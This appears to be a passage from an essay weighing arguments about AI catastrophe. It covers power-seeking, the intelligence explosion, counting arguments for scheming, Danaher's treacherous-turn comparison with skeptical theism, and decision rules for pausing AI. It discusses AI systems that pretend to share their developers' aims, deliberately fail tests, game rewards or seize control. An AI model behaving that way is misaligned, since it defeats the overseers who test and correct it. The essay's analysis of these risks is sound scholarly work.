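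One commenter took Goertzel more seriously for this honesty, but it doesn't make his optimism more accurate. The commenter pointed out that Goertzel had run an AI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and believed he was close to success when the bubble burst. Eleven years later, human-level AI still looked far off.

Someone else in the discussion suggested tracing each intuition to its cause. We should count the intuition if its cause would be evidence when written out properly, and discount it otherwise. The engineer's four steps get very different results on this test.

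Her first step, that companies will build systems more capable than any person, depends least on intuition, because researchers measure how quickly AI is improving. Ordinary evidence about what customers want supports the second step, that these systems will pursue goals. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* argues that armies will often prefer a drone that plans its own attack to one that waits for a slow human, and that an AI that can run a factory is more useful than one that only gives advice.

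Grace replies that customers will also pay for less single-minded systems if relentless pursuit of a goal causes damage, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules and could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep houses tidy. So evidence that companies will build systems with goals is not yet evidence that they will build systems that pursue those goals regardless of the damage.

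The third step, that the systems' goals will conflict with what people want, has much less support. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable system will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this runs together three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore seek power.
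- They will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control.

The philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for an AI takeover requires that an AI would actually seize power, but most of the evidence supports only the claim that power would help it achieve its goals.

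In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to fill the gap with mathematics. They proved that, in certain simple worlds, most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping options open over shutting down. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown, and someone assigns ten different rewards to those states at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in ten.

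Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, where an agent can wander forever among harmless states such as counting sheep. If 90 such states replace the shutdown state, the best reward falls in Dreamland in 90 cases out of 99. By the same reasoning, nearly all agents would choose Dreamland. If that is true, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if the prediction is silly because a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent will do.

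Developers don't assign goals at random. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing dozens of other crimes he could commit against her wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Grace notes that a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI trained on photographs of faces hardly ever does. An AI that learns human values from examples may likewise avoid the gross omissions people make when they try to write those values down.

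Thorstad's evidence that AI will learn good values is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it gave good moral reasons for refusing. This shows that a model can say what people would find wrong, but not that it will act accordingly. The model that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 could presumably have explained why honesty matters, yet it was less honest with users than its predecessor. Still, that fault falls far short of seeking control over humanity.

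So the shared-intuition reply leaves the first step mostly intact but seriously weakens the third. It also weakens the fourth, since nobody has observed a struggle between people and more capable systems with conflicting goals. But the engineer can't treat an unproved step as false. Thorstad shows that several arguments for the third step fail, which leaves open how likely that step is.

### Can argument alone overturn common sense?

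People accepted physics over common sense only after physicists had made predictions and checked them. Skeptics can fairly object that the case for an AI takeover has no comparable record of tested predictions. They also distrust long arguments, with some reason. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 percent.

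However, people have sometimes reached correct conclusions by argument before observation confirmed them. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Soon afterward Leo Szilard realized that a chain reaction could release such power if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He was right, but he didn't know which element would work, and his early candidates failed. Experiments in 1939 showed that uranium releases extra neutrons when it splits. A skeptic in 1934 could reasonably have withheld belief until someone found such an element, but she would have been wrong to call the idea absurd.

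The case for expecting an AI takeover has some small confirmations of this kind. Thorstad describes an agent that put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Both examples fit the worry that AI systems will learn something their developers didn't intend. Thorstad objects that these systems are very simple and that broad training makes such mistakes rarer.

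He applies the demand for evidence most thoroughly to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds people. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

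- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest can't go any faster, the whole becomes only ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
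- Huge increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in measures such as chess ratings.

Thorstad calls a claim "extraordinary" if it is improbable before we look at the specific evidence, so it matters where that low probability comes from. If it came from a feeling of strangeness, the argument from range would undercut it. But Thorstad has a better basis for it. Many things grow quickly for a while and then level off, and that pattern doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about minds.

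Thorstad's point about chess ratings is less secure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that these ratings are logarithms, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which ability consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizons now provide one, but Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon might mean only that a system never fails at one fairly narrow kind of task.

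Ord agrees that growth toward infinity is harder to get than some recent models imply. The time for each round of improvement would have to shrink toward zero, and he thinks it will probably hit a minimum. But growth could still be very fast. Suppose each round makes AI 10 percent better, so that ability doubles in about seven rounds. If a round takes six months, doubling takes a little over three and a half years. If automation cuts a round to one week and no further, doubling takes about seven weeks. Ord expects such growth to level off eventually, perhaps because of limits on hardware or training data, and possibly well below the physical limit on intelligence.

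*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, uses this kind of distinction against Thorstad and other critics. It argues that a weaker version of the intelligence explosion is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but treats rapid, dangerous change as a serious possibility.

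Thorstad's skepticism therefore remains an objection to the most dramatic forecasts. He recognizes that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but says their proponents have more to prove. Slower progress gives people time to react and rival systems time to compete. Proponents would also have to show that less powerful systems could cause an enormous catastrophe, when even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail. He adds that a distant danger is less urgent, but this point is weaker than it was in 2024 because AI can now finish tasks that take people a week.

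### A record of failed prophecies

A skeptic can also ignore minds and count how often people have wrongly predicted doom or utopia. Thorstad's example is a famous 1960 model, in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Their formula was close to 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that day. This gives about 3.5 billion people for 1975, 6.7 billion for 2000 and 26 billion for 2020. The real figures were about 4, 6 and 8 billion, so the curve stayed fairly close for four decades but was far too high by 2020.

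Grace mentions the related fear of a "population bomb" as a case where a compelling abstract argument didn't fit the world. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but on a far smaller scale, partly because farmers adopted better crops.

It is hard to decide which past predictions are comparable. Von Foerster's curve is a good reason not to extend AI trends to infinity, since the mathematics is nearly the same, but it is irrelevant to what a more capable system would do to people. Religious prophecies of the end of the world had no measurements behind them. Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987 and the worst never happened,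 so someone who counts only disasters would list the warning as a false alarm.

Survivorship bias also affects the record of extinction predictions, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. If 20 past dangers had each carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 12 percent, but any survivors would look back on 20 failed predictions. They would see the same record if each danger had carried a 1 percent chance.

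This excuse applies only to predictions of extinction. People would have noticed if a predicted famine or utopia had arrived, so the skeptic can still count those failures. That record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of catastrophe, but it doesn't justify being sure that none will come. By the calculation used earlier for acne patients, 20 failures in 20 comparable predictions would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 percent.

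### A Moorean shift without the sense of absurdity

One of Grace's arguments is a Moorean shift that relies on intuition about a familiar case. She takes the standard case for an AI catastrophe and replaces AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and they can do far more than any individual. The same reasoning implies that they will take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity, so something in the corporate version of the argument must be false or missing.

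An obvious answer is that corporations, unlike groups of AI systems, consist of people. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include this difference and depend on it. That is a fair demand, and it leads the engineer to ask what keeps corporations under control and whether it would work on AI, which are better questions than whether a takeover sounds absurd.

With such evidence, she can reject the conclusion without relying on her sense of absurdity. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives the first step a 95 percent chance because of the measurements and the second 80 percent because of what customers want. She gives the third 40 percent because of Thorstad's objections, and the fourth 25 percent because of people's head start. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true, the chance that all four are true is about 8 percent. She therefore thinks the conclusion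 is probably false, and she can say which steps she doubts and why.

The skeptic's doubts don't justify treating the conclusion as absurd. To lower the total probability to one in 10,000 without changing her first two figures, she would have to give the last two steps a combined chance of about one in 7,600. Neither Thorstad's objections nor Grace's justify a figure that low. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

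## If intuition fails here, does that favor alarm, reassurance or agnosticism?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer put the odds of an AI disaster at 1 to 99, a 1 percent chance, before she read the magazine. She thinks she would be 20 times as likely to meet an argument this convincing if a disaster were coming, so the argument multiplies her odds by 20. She also thinks she would be 10 times as likely to find the idea absurd if no disaster were coming, so her sense of absurdity divides her odds by 10. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, her odds end at 2 to 99. The table shows how her odds change if one or both carry no information.

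| What carries information | Odds of disaster | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The argument and the sense of absurdity | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| Only the argument | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Only the sense of absurdity | 1 to 990 | 0.1% |
| Neither | 1 to 99 | 1% |

If she learns that her sense of absurdity is worthless, her estimate rises from 2 to 17 percent, although she has found no new evidence for a disaster.

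But skeptics point out that the argument also depends partly on intuitions about what very capable minds would do. If those intuitions are equally worthless, she goes back to 1 percent. More plausibly, the argument and the sense of absurdity each keep some force. If the argument multiplies her odds by 5 and the sense of absurdity halves them, she ends at about 2.5 percent, close to where she began. Whether she should become more worried depends on which of the two loses more force.

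### The starting odds need a source too

The engineer's starting estimate of 1 percent affects her conclusion as much as the argument does. If she had started at 10 percent, the argument alone would have taken her to 69 percent, and from 0.1 percent, to only 2 percent. She may also have chosen 1 percent because a takeover sounded strange. In that case she counted the strangeness twice, and if strangeness carries no information, she has no basis for her starting estimate either.

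Someone who can't rely on intuition here could look for a track record instead. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, shows how little this settles. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. Some bloggers call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

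Both records have faults. By the calculation used for the acne patients, a hundred harmless inventions are compatible with a risk of up to 3 percent from the next one. And some early human species probably evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out by them. But even after correcting these faults, the engineer wouldn't know whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species.

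The same disagreement appears in *Contra Hanson on AI risk*. One side sees no reason to be more than 90 percent confident that AI will advance at a survivable pace. The other replies that rates taken from historical trends may look arbitrary, but an appeal to uncertainty alone provides no rate. This objection is fair because a trend at least produces a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

### From "nobody knows" to "carry on"

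The best-known case for reassurance starts from ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

He also explains why people might argue themselves into fear. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than one about how a transformed world would fit together. People who speculate for long enough therefore become pessimistic. This is a good reason for the engineer to reduce her factor of 20, because convincing stories of disaster would exist even if no disaster were coming.

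Cowen expects critics to ask whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived through decades of relative safety and slow technological change, and he thinks that period is ending whatever they do about AI. The printing press contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He isn't against safety research and has funded some. Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) summarizes his view that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk.

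In his reply, Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He asks readers to imagine a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, or they might have died long ago. Someone who lists a hundred possibilities could give extinction a 1 percent chance, and someone who lists more than two hundred could put it below half a percent. This way of estimating the risk can't be right, because the chance that the aliens are hostile doesn't depend on how many other stories people can invent.

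He also rejects treating an unproved danger as no danger. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, even though nobody had studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety. But his own rule for ignorance has a similar fault. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50 percent chance. If AI could bring extinction, a golden age or something in between, someone who knew nothing about these outcomes would have to give each 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. Alexander estimates a 33 percent chance of extinction, which he says he reached after long thought, but the post doesn't show how.

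A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* concludes more modestly that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. This is sensible advice for people who put the risk at 0.01 percent or 99 percent, but it doesn't specify what estimate they should converge on.

### Counting the goals an AI could have

Some arguments for alarm also rest on counting possibilities. A superhuman AI might have any of a vast number of goals, and people could survive under only a few of them. So unless developers have a reliable way to choose the goal, the AI will probably have a deadly one.

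Carlsmith discussed a more specific version in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. To do well in training, an honest AI must have roughly the goals its developers reward, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well until it has power is the best way to achieve it. Among the possible systems that would do well in training, there are therefore "more" schemers than honest ones, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

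Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 problems out of 100 million. A rule that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so a rule picked at random from those that fit the training problems would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. By this reasoning, the network should have learned nothing useful, but it learned to add.

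Networks that fit their training data but fail on new cases are easy to find. In another experiment, researchers rewarded networks for failing on new cases, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and ended at one that got 98.5 percent of new cases right. The network that training produces is evidently not a random pick from all those that fit the data.

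Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another should consider them equally likely. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to often end up balanced on a corner.

They also question whether an AI has a goal in the sense the argument requires. On their view, training gives a system many habits, and people describe those habits as a goal when that is a convenient summary. If so, no separate part of the system could hold an alien goal while the behavior stayed good. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

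That figure needs more support than the parody provides. If counting provides no information, a person should return to her estimate from before she counted, which might be 0.1 percent or 20 percent. To justify 0.1 percent, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence that training disfavors schemers. They offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it sees an opportunity. This evidence is suggestive, but they present it only briefly.

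Carlsmith made a similar point in his response. In his example, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Then you learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but that is little evidence about what he eats. Likewise, networks' ability to learn addition doesn't show which goals they learn, unless whatever makes training favor addition also makes it favor honesty. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was not rigorous, and said that evidence about what training favors could quickly outweigh it.

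Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, defended a version of counting that gives simpler possibilities more weight. This version correctly predicts that networks learn to add, since addition is simpler than a random list of answers. But he thinks it still predicts bad goals, because "have some goal or other" is a shorter instruction than "be helpful". He applies this only to systems that can already plan and deceive well, and agrees that counting provides negligible evidence about other systems. His argument depends on a measure of simplicity that fits neural networks, and an instruction that is short in English may not be simple for a network to learn.

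A small experiment shows that changing the training data can change which goal a program learns. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. It didn't learn any of the countless odd rules that also fitted those games. This is encouraging, but such a simple program doesn't know it is being trained and has no reason to pretend to have the goal its trainers want.

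*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain why more careful counting alone can't fix the method. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
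- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. The same is true for an AI whose goal is picked "at random" from the space of goals. A comment by the post's author gives a biological example. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but real animals that intelligent often have legs because evolution favored them. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that favors not killing people as strongly as evolution favored legs.

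One commenter replied that a bet can show that people who claim to have no probability for doom do have one. The bettor, who lives somewhere the outcome can't affect them, wins a billion dollars if AI spares humanity and pays one cent if it doesn't. Almost anyone would accept, but accepting shows only that they give survival a chance of more than about one in 100 billion, which nearly every optimist, pessimist and agnostic would already grant.

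Counting arguments therefore add less to the case for alarm than their defenders hope, and the question becomes what training favors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the conditions for an AI to deceive people in order to disempower them. The most uncertain, according to the paper, is whether training will produce harmful long-term goals.

People who are alarmed can accept that uncertainty and still be worried. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says the possibility that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them lowers the risk of catastrophe, but not to zero. That alone is a weak case for alarm, since the risk could still be one in a billion, but he says he isn't relying on tiny chances of enormous harm. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at somewhere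 near 10 percent.

### Reasons that point both ways

An agnostic might say that, since no one can settle on a number, the consequences of AI can't guide anyone's decisions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines when ignorance of consequences has this effect in *Cluelessness* (2016). In one of her examples, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants may be a murderous dictator. But not helping the lady could lead to a dictator in the same way. The two outcomes are equally plausible, so we can ignore both when deciding what to do. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks the principle of indifference is safe to use here, even though nobody can state exactly when it is safe in general.

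Complex cluelessness is harder. It arises when there are real reasons to expect one action to have better long-term effects, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be good. These arguments are not symmetric, so we can't cancel one against the other.

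Deciding whether to pause AI development seems to be the complex kind of case. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, but it might also delay cures for diseases or let less careful developers take the lead. The engineer has no common measure for weighing these reasons against each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, she can't dismiss even the old lady's case so easily.

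Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases a reasonable person has a range of probabilities and not a single one. The engineer's range might run from 1 to 17 percent. Suppose that pausing has the better expected result if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, and continuing has the better expected result if it is below. The probabilities in her range then disagree about what to do, and Greaves sets out three rules for such cases:

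- A liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. It permits both pausing and continuing.
- A restrictive rule forbids any action if some alternative is better on even one probability in the range. It forbids both.
- A third rule says that it is indeterminate whether either action is permissible.

None of these implies that the engineer should carry on as before. If she ignores the risk because she can't put a number on it, she is acting as if the chance were at the bottom of her range, and her ignorance gives her no reason to favor that end. Greaves also allows for a simpler view, on which a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it. That would simplify the engineer's decision without giving her better grounds for the number.

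### When good behavior proves nothing

The engineer may not be able to settle the matter by observation instead of argument. Developers could test an AI repeatedly in a sealed environment and release it once it had behaved well often enough. Bostrom's objection to this plan is the treacherous turn, mentioned earlier: a hostile AI might behave well until nobody could stop it.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this objection to a defense of belief in God. A standard argument against God's existence starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer that burns to death in a forest fire without anyone ever knowing. The deer's suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Skeptical theists reply that humans understand too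 little to judge. God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so suffering's seeming pointless doesn't show that it is.

Both replies block an inference from how things seem to how they are by appealing to a mind that sees much further than ours. Danaher, who lectured in law at Galway, notes some differences but doesn't think they spoil the comparison. God is supposed to have created everything and to be maximally intelligent and powerful, not just far superior to people. Skeptical theists also explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent good.

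Critics say that skeptical theism undermines everyday moral judgment. In one example, a believer finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If terrible suffering may always serve some greater good, how can she know that she ought to help? Danaher asks whether accepting the treacherous turn has similarly troubling implications. He doesn't judge whether skeptical theists' replies to the objection succeed.

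The harm would be narrower, affecting only what people believe about AI, but it could still be large. Bostrom suggests that a hostile AI might also hide its abilities by deliberately failing tests. If so, a dangerous AI might already exist. Danaher writes that, for all anyone could tell, Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that played a television quiz, might have been "merely biding their time".

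He draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that the idea should be rejected because it leads to something absurd, an argument known as a reductio ad absurdum. People have learned a lot about machines by testing them, and it would be absurd to give that up and start suspecting a quiz program. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and everyone sensibly ignores this in daily life. On this view, AI may still be dangerous, but careful testing remains a good way to find out.

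The other conclusion is that Bostrom isn't worried enough. If people should take such hidden plans seriously, they should shut down all AI research at once and hope that no existing system has passed the point of no return. Danaher thinks one of the differences from theism supports this conclusion. If God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of his intentions, but we would see a superintelligence only in the artificial setting of its tests, which would give us much less evidence of its intentions.

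Danaher anticipates the reply that advanced AI would also bring great benefits. He answers that people could recognize short-term benefits by enjoying them, but an AI that helps people for years may still have plans that harm them later. In his view, the debate needs a standard for which possibilities are worth taking seriously. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) asks whether AI could overcome the human limitations that skeptical theists appeal to, and argues that this won't ultimately matter to their defense.

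A better reply to both of Danaher's conclusions is that evidence can become weaker without becoming worthless. Suppose, with invented figures, that before testing there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is hostile, and that a friendly AI passes every test 95 percent of the time.

| Kind of AI | Chance that a hostile one passes | Chance it is hostile, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor at deception | 20% | 2.3% |
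| Excellent at deception | 95% | 10% |

If the AI is poor at deception, passing the tests is good evidence that it is friendly. If it is excellent at deception, passing isn't evidence either way, and the chance that it is hostile stays at 10 percent. The possibility of a treacherous turn can therefore remove a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't add any reason for alarm beyond whatever there was before the tests.

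This answers the worry about Watson. The engineers who built it had good grounds, apart from its behavior, for thinking it couldn't plan anything, so it belonged in the first row. Today's models are harder to place, especially since some of them write that they suspect they are being tested. Developers need a way to measure a model's ability to deceive without relying on its cooperation. Even when they know the chance is still 10 percent, they have to decide whether that is low enough to release the model.

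### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Economists have studied how to make such decisions when nobody can agree on the probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) begins with the problem of missing data. In an election poll from May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people sampled had responded. Without any assumption about those who didn't respond, the poll showed only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. A larger poll with the same response rate would not have narrowed this range.

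Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond are like respondents who share traits such as age and sex. This assumption gives a single figure, but there is little reason to believe it. Dominitz and Manski call strong conclusions of this kind "incredible certitude". They also warn against the opposite error, nihilism, which ignores credible information. They prefer weaker assumptions. For example, if support for Trump differed by at most 5 percentage points between the two groups, his overall support was between about 49 and 59 percent.

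They treat extrapolation from one population to another as the same kind of problem as missing poll responses. We have no data on superhuman systems that nobody has built, just as a poll has no data on the people who never answered it. Assuming that the next model will fail at most slightly more often than the last one narrows the possibilities, but that assumption is credible only if the two models differ by a small step.

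After deciding what is possible, a person must still choose an action. Dominitz and Manski advise first discarding any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If several actions remain, she needs a rule for choosing among them. The table gives invented payoffs for continuing and pausing AI development. Regret is how far an action's payoff falls short of the best payoff available in the same situation.

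| Action | Payoff if AI would be safe | Payoff if AI would be disastrous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff. Here that action is pausing, since its worst payoff is 30 and the worst payoff from continuing is 0. Leonard Savage thought this rule too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret, which chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the payoff lost by not choosing the better action. Here that action is continuing, since its maximum regret is 30 points, if AI turns out to be disastrous, while the maximum regret from pausing is 70, if AI turns out to be safe.

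Two people who use different decision rules can therefore agree that they know nothing about how likely a disaster is, agree on every payoff, and still choose opposite actions. Manski and Dominitz have argued for minimax regret in other work, but they say decision theory gives no basis for ranking either rule as more intelligent.

The payoffs matter as well. Scoring a disaster at 0 makes it only 30 points worse than a pause, which is surely too mild if the disaster is extinction. If a disaster scores −600 instead, the largest regret from continuing is 630, and both rules say to pause. Someone who went by expected payoff would pause only if the chance of disaster was above 10 percent, so they would continue at the engineer's estimate of 2 percent but pause at her estimate of 17 percent.

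Maximin and minimax regret both involve implicit probabilities. Maximin gives the same answer as treating each action's worst outcome as certain. With two actions and two possible situations, minimax regret picks the action with the higher expected payoff at even odds, the same 50 percent that Alexander would give to a statement about bloxors. Someone who thinks disaster is possible but far less likely than not may reasonably want a rule that takes this into account.

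The table also helps show that Cowen's case for continuing depends on a political forecast. Suppose a pause wouldn't work, because other developers would carry on and cause the same disaster. Pausing would then score −600 in the second column, just as continuing does, and would still score worse in the first. It would never be better than continuing, so Dominitz and Manski would discard it before applying any rule. Cowen does think that international cooperation is unavailable, citing the stalemate at the World Trade Organization and the war in Ukraine. He may be entitled to be confident about this, since people have far more experience with governments than with superhuman AI. But someone who shares his agnosticism about AI could reject his case if they made a different forecast about cooperation.
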